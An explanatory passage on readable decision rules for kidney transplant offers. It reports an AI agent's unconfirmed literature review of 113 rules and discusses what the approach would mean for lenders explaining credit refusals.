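Readable rules also let the researchers look for bad habits in past decisions. An AI agent compared 113 rules with medical literature that it had selected, and recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors, and considering the opposite decision for eight. One of the eight would have skipped the order for certain kidneys from donors with high creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplant. This was a trial of the method, and doctors have not confirmed the agent's recommendations. If the agent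 is right about a rule, changing it would affect every future kidney that matches the rule, a benefit that the break-even account leaves out.

A lender that copied this design would give readable grounds mainly to people whose cases were clear. In the kidney study, the two readable models agreed on about 94 percent of the best kidneys and 95 percent of the worst, but on only 56 percent of those in one middle band. A lender's rules would probably leave applicants near the pass mark undecided, and these are the people for whom correcting a small mistake is most likely to change the result. If an opaque model then refused them, US law would still require the lender to give accurate reasons, which it would have to extract from the model.
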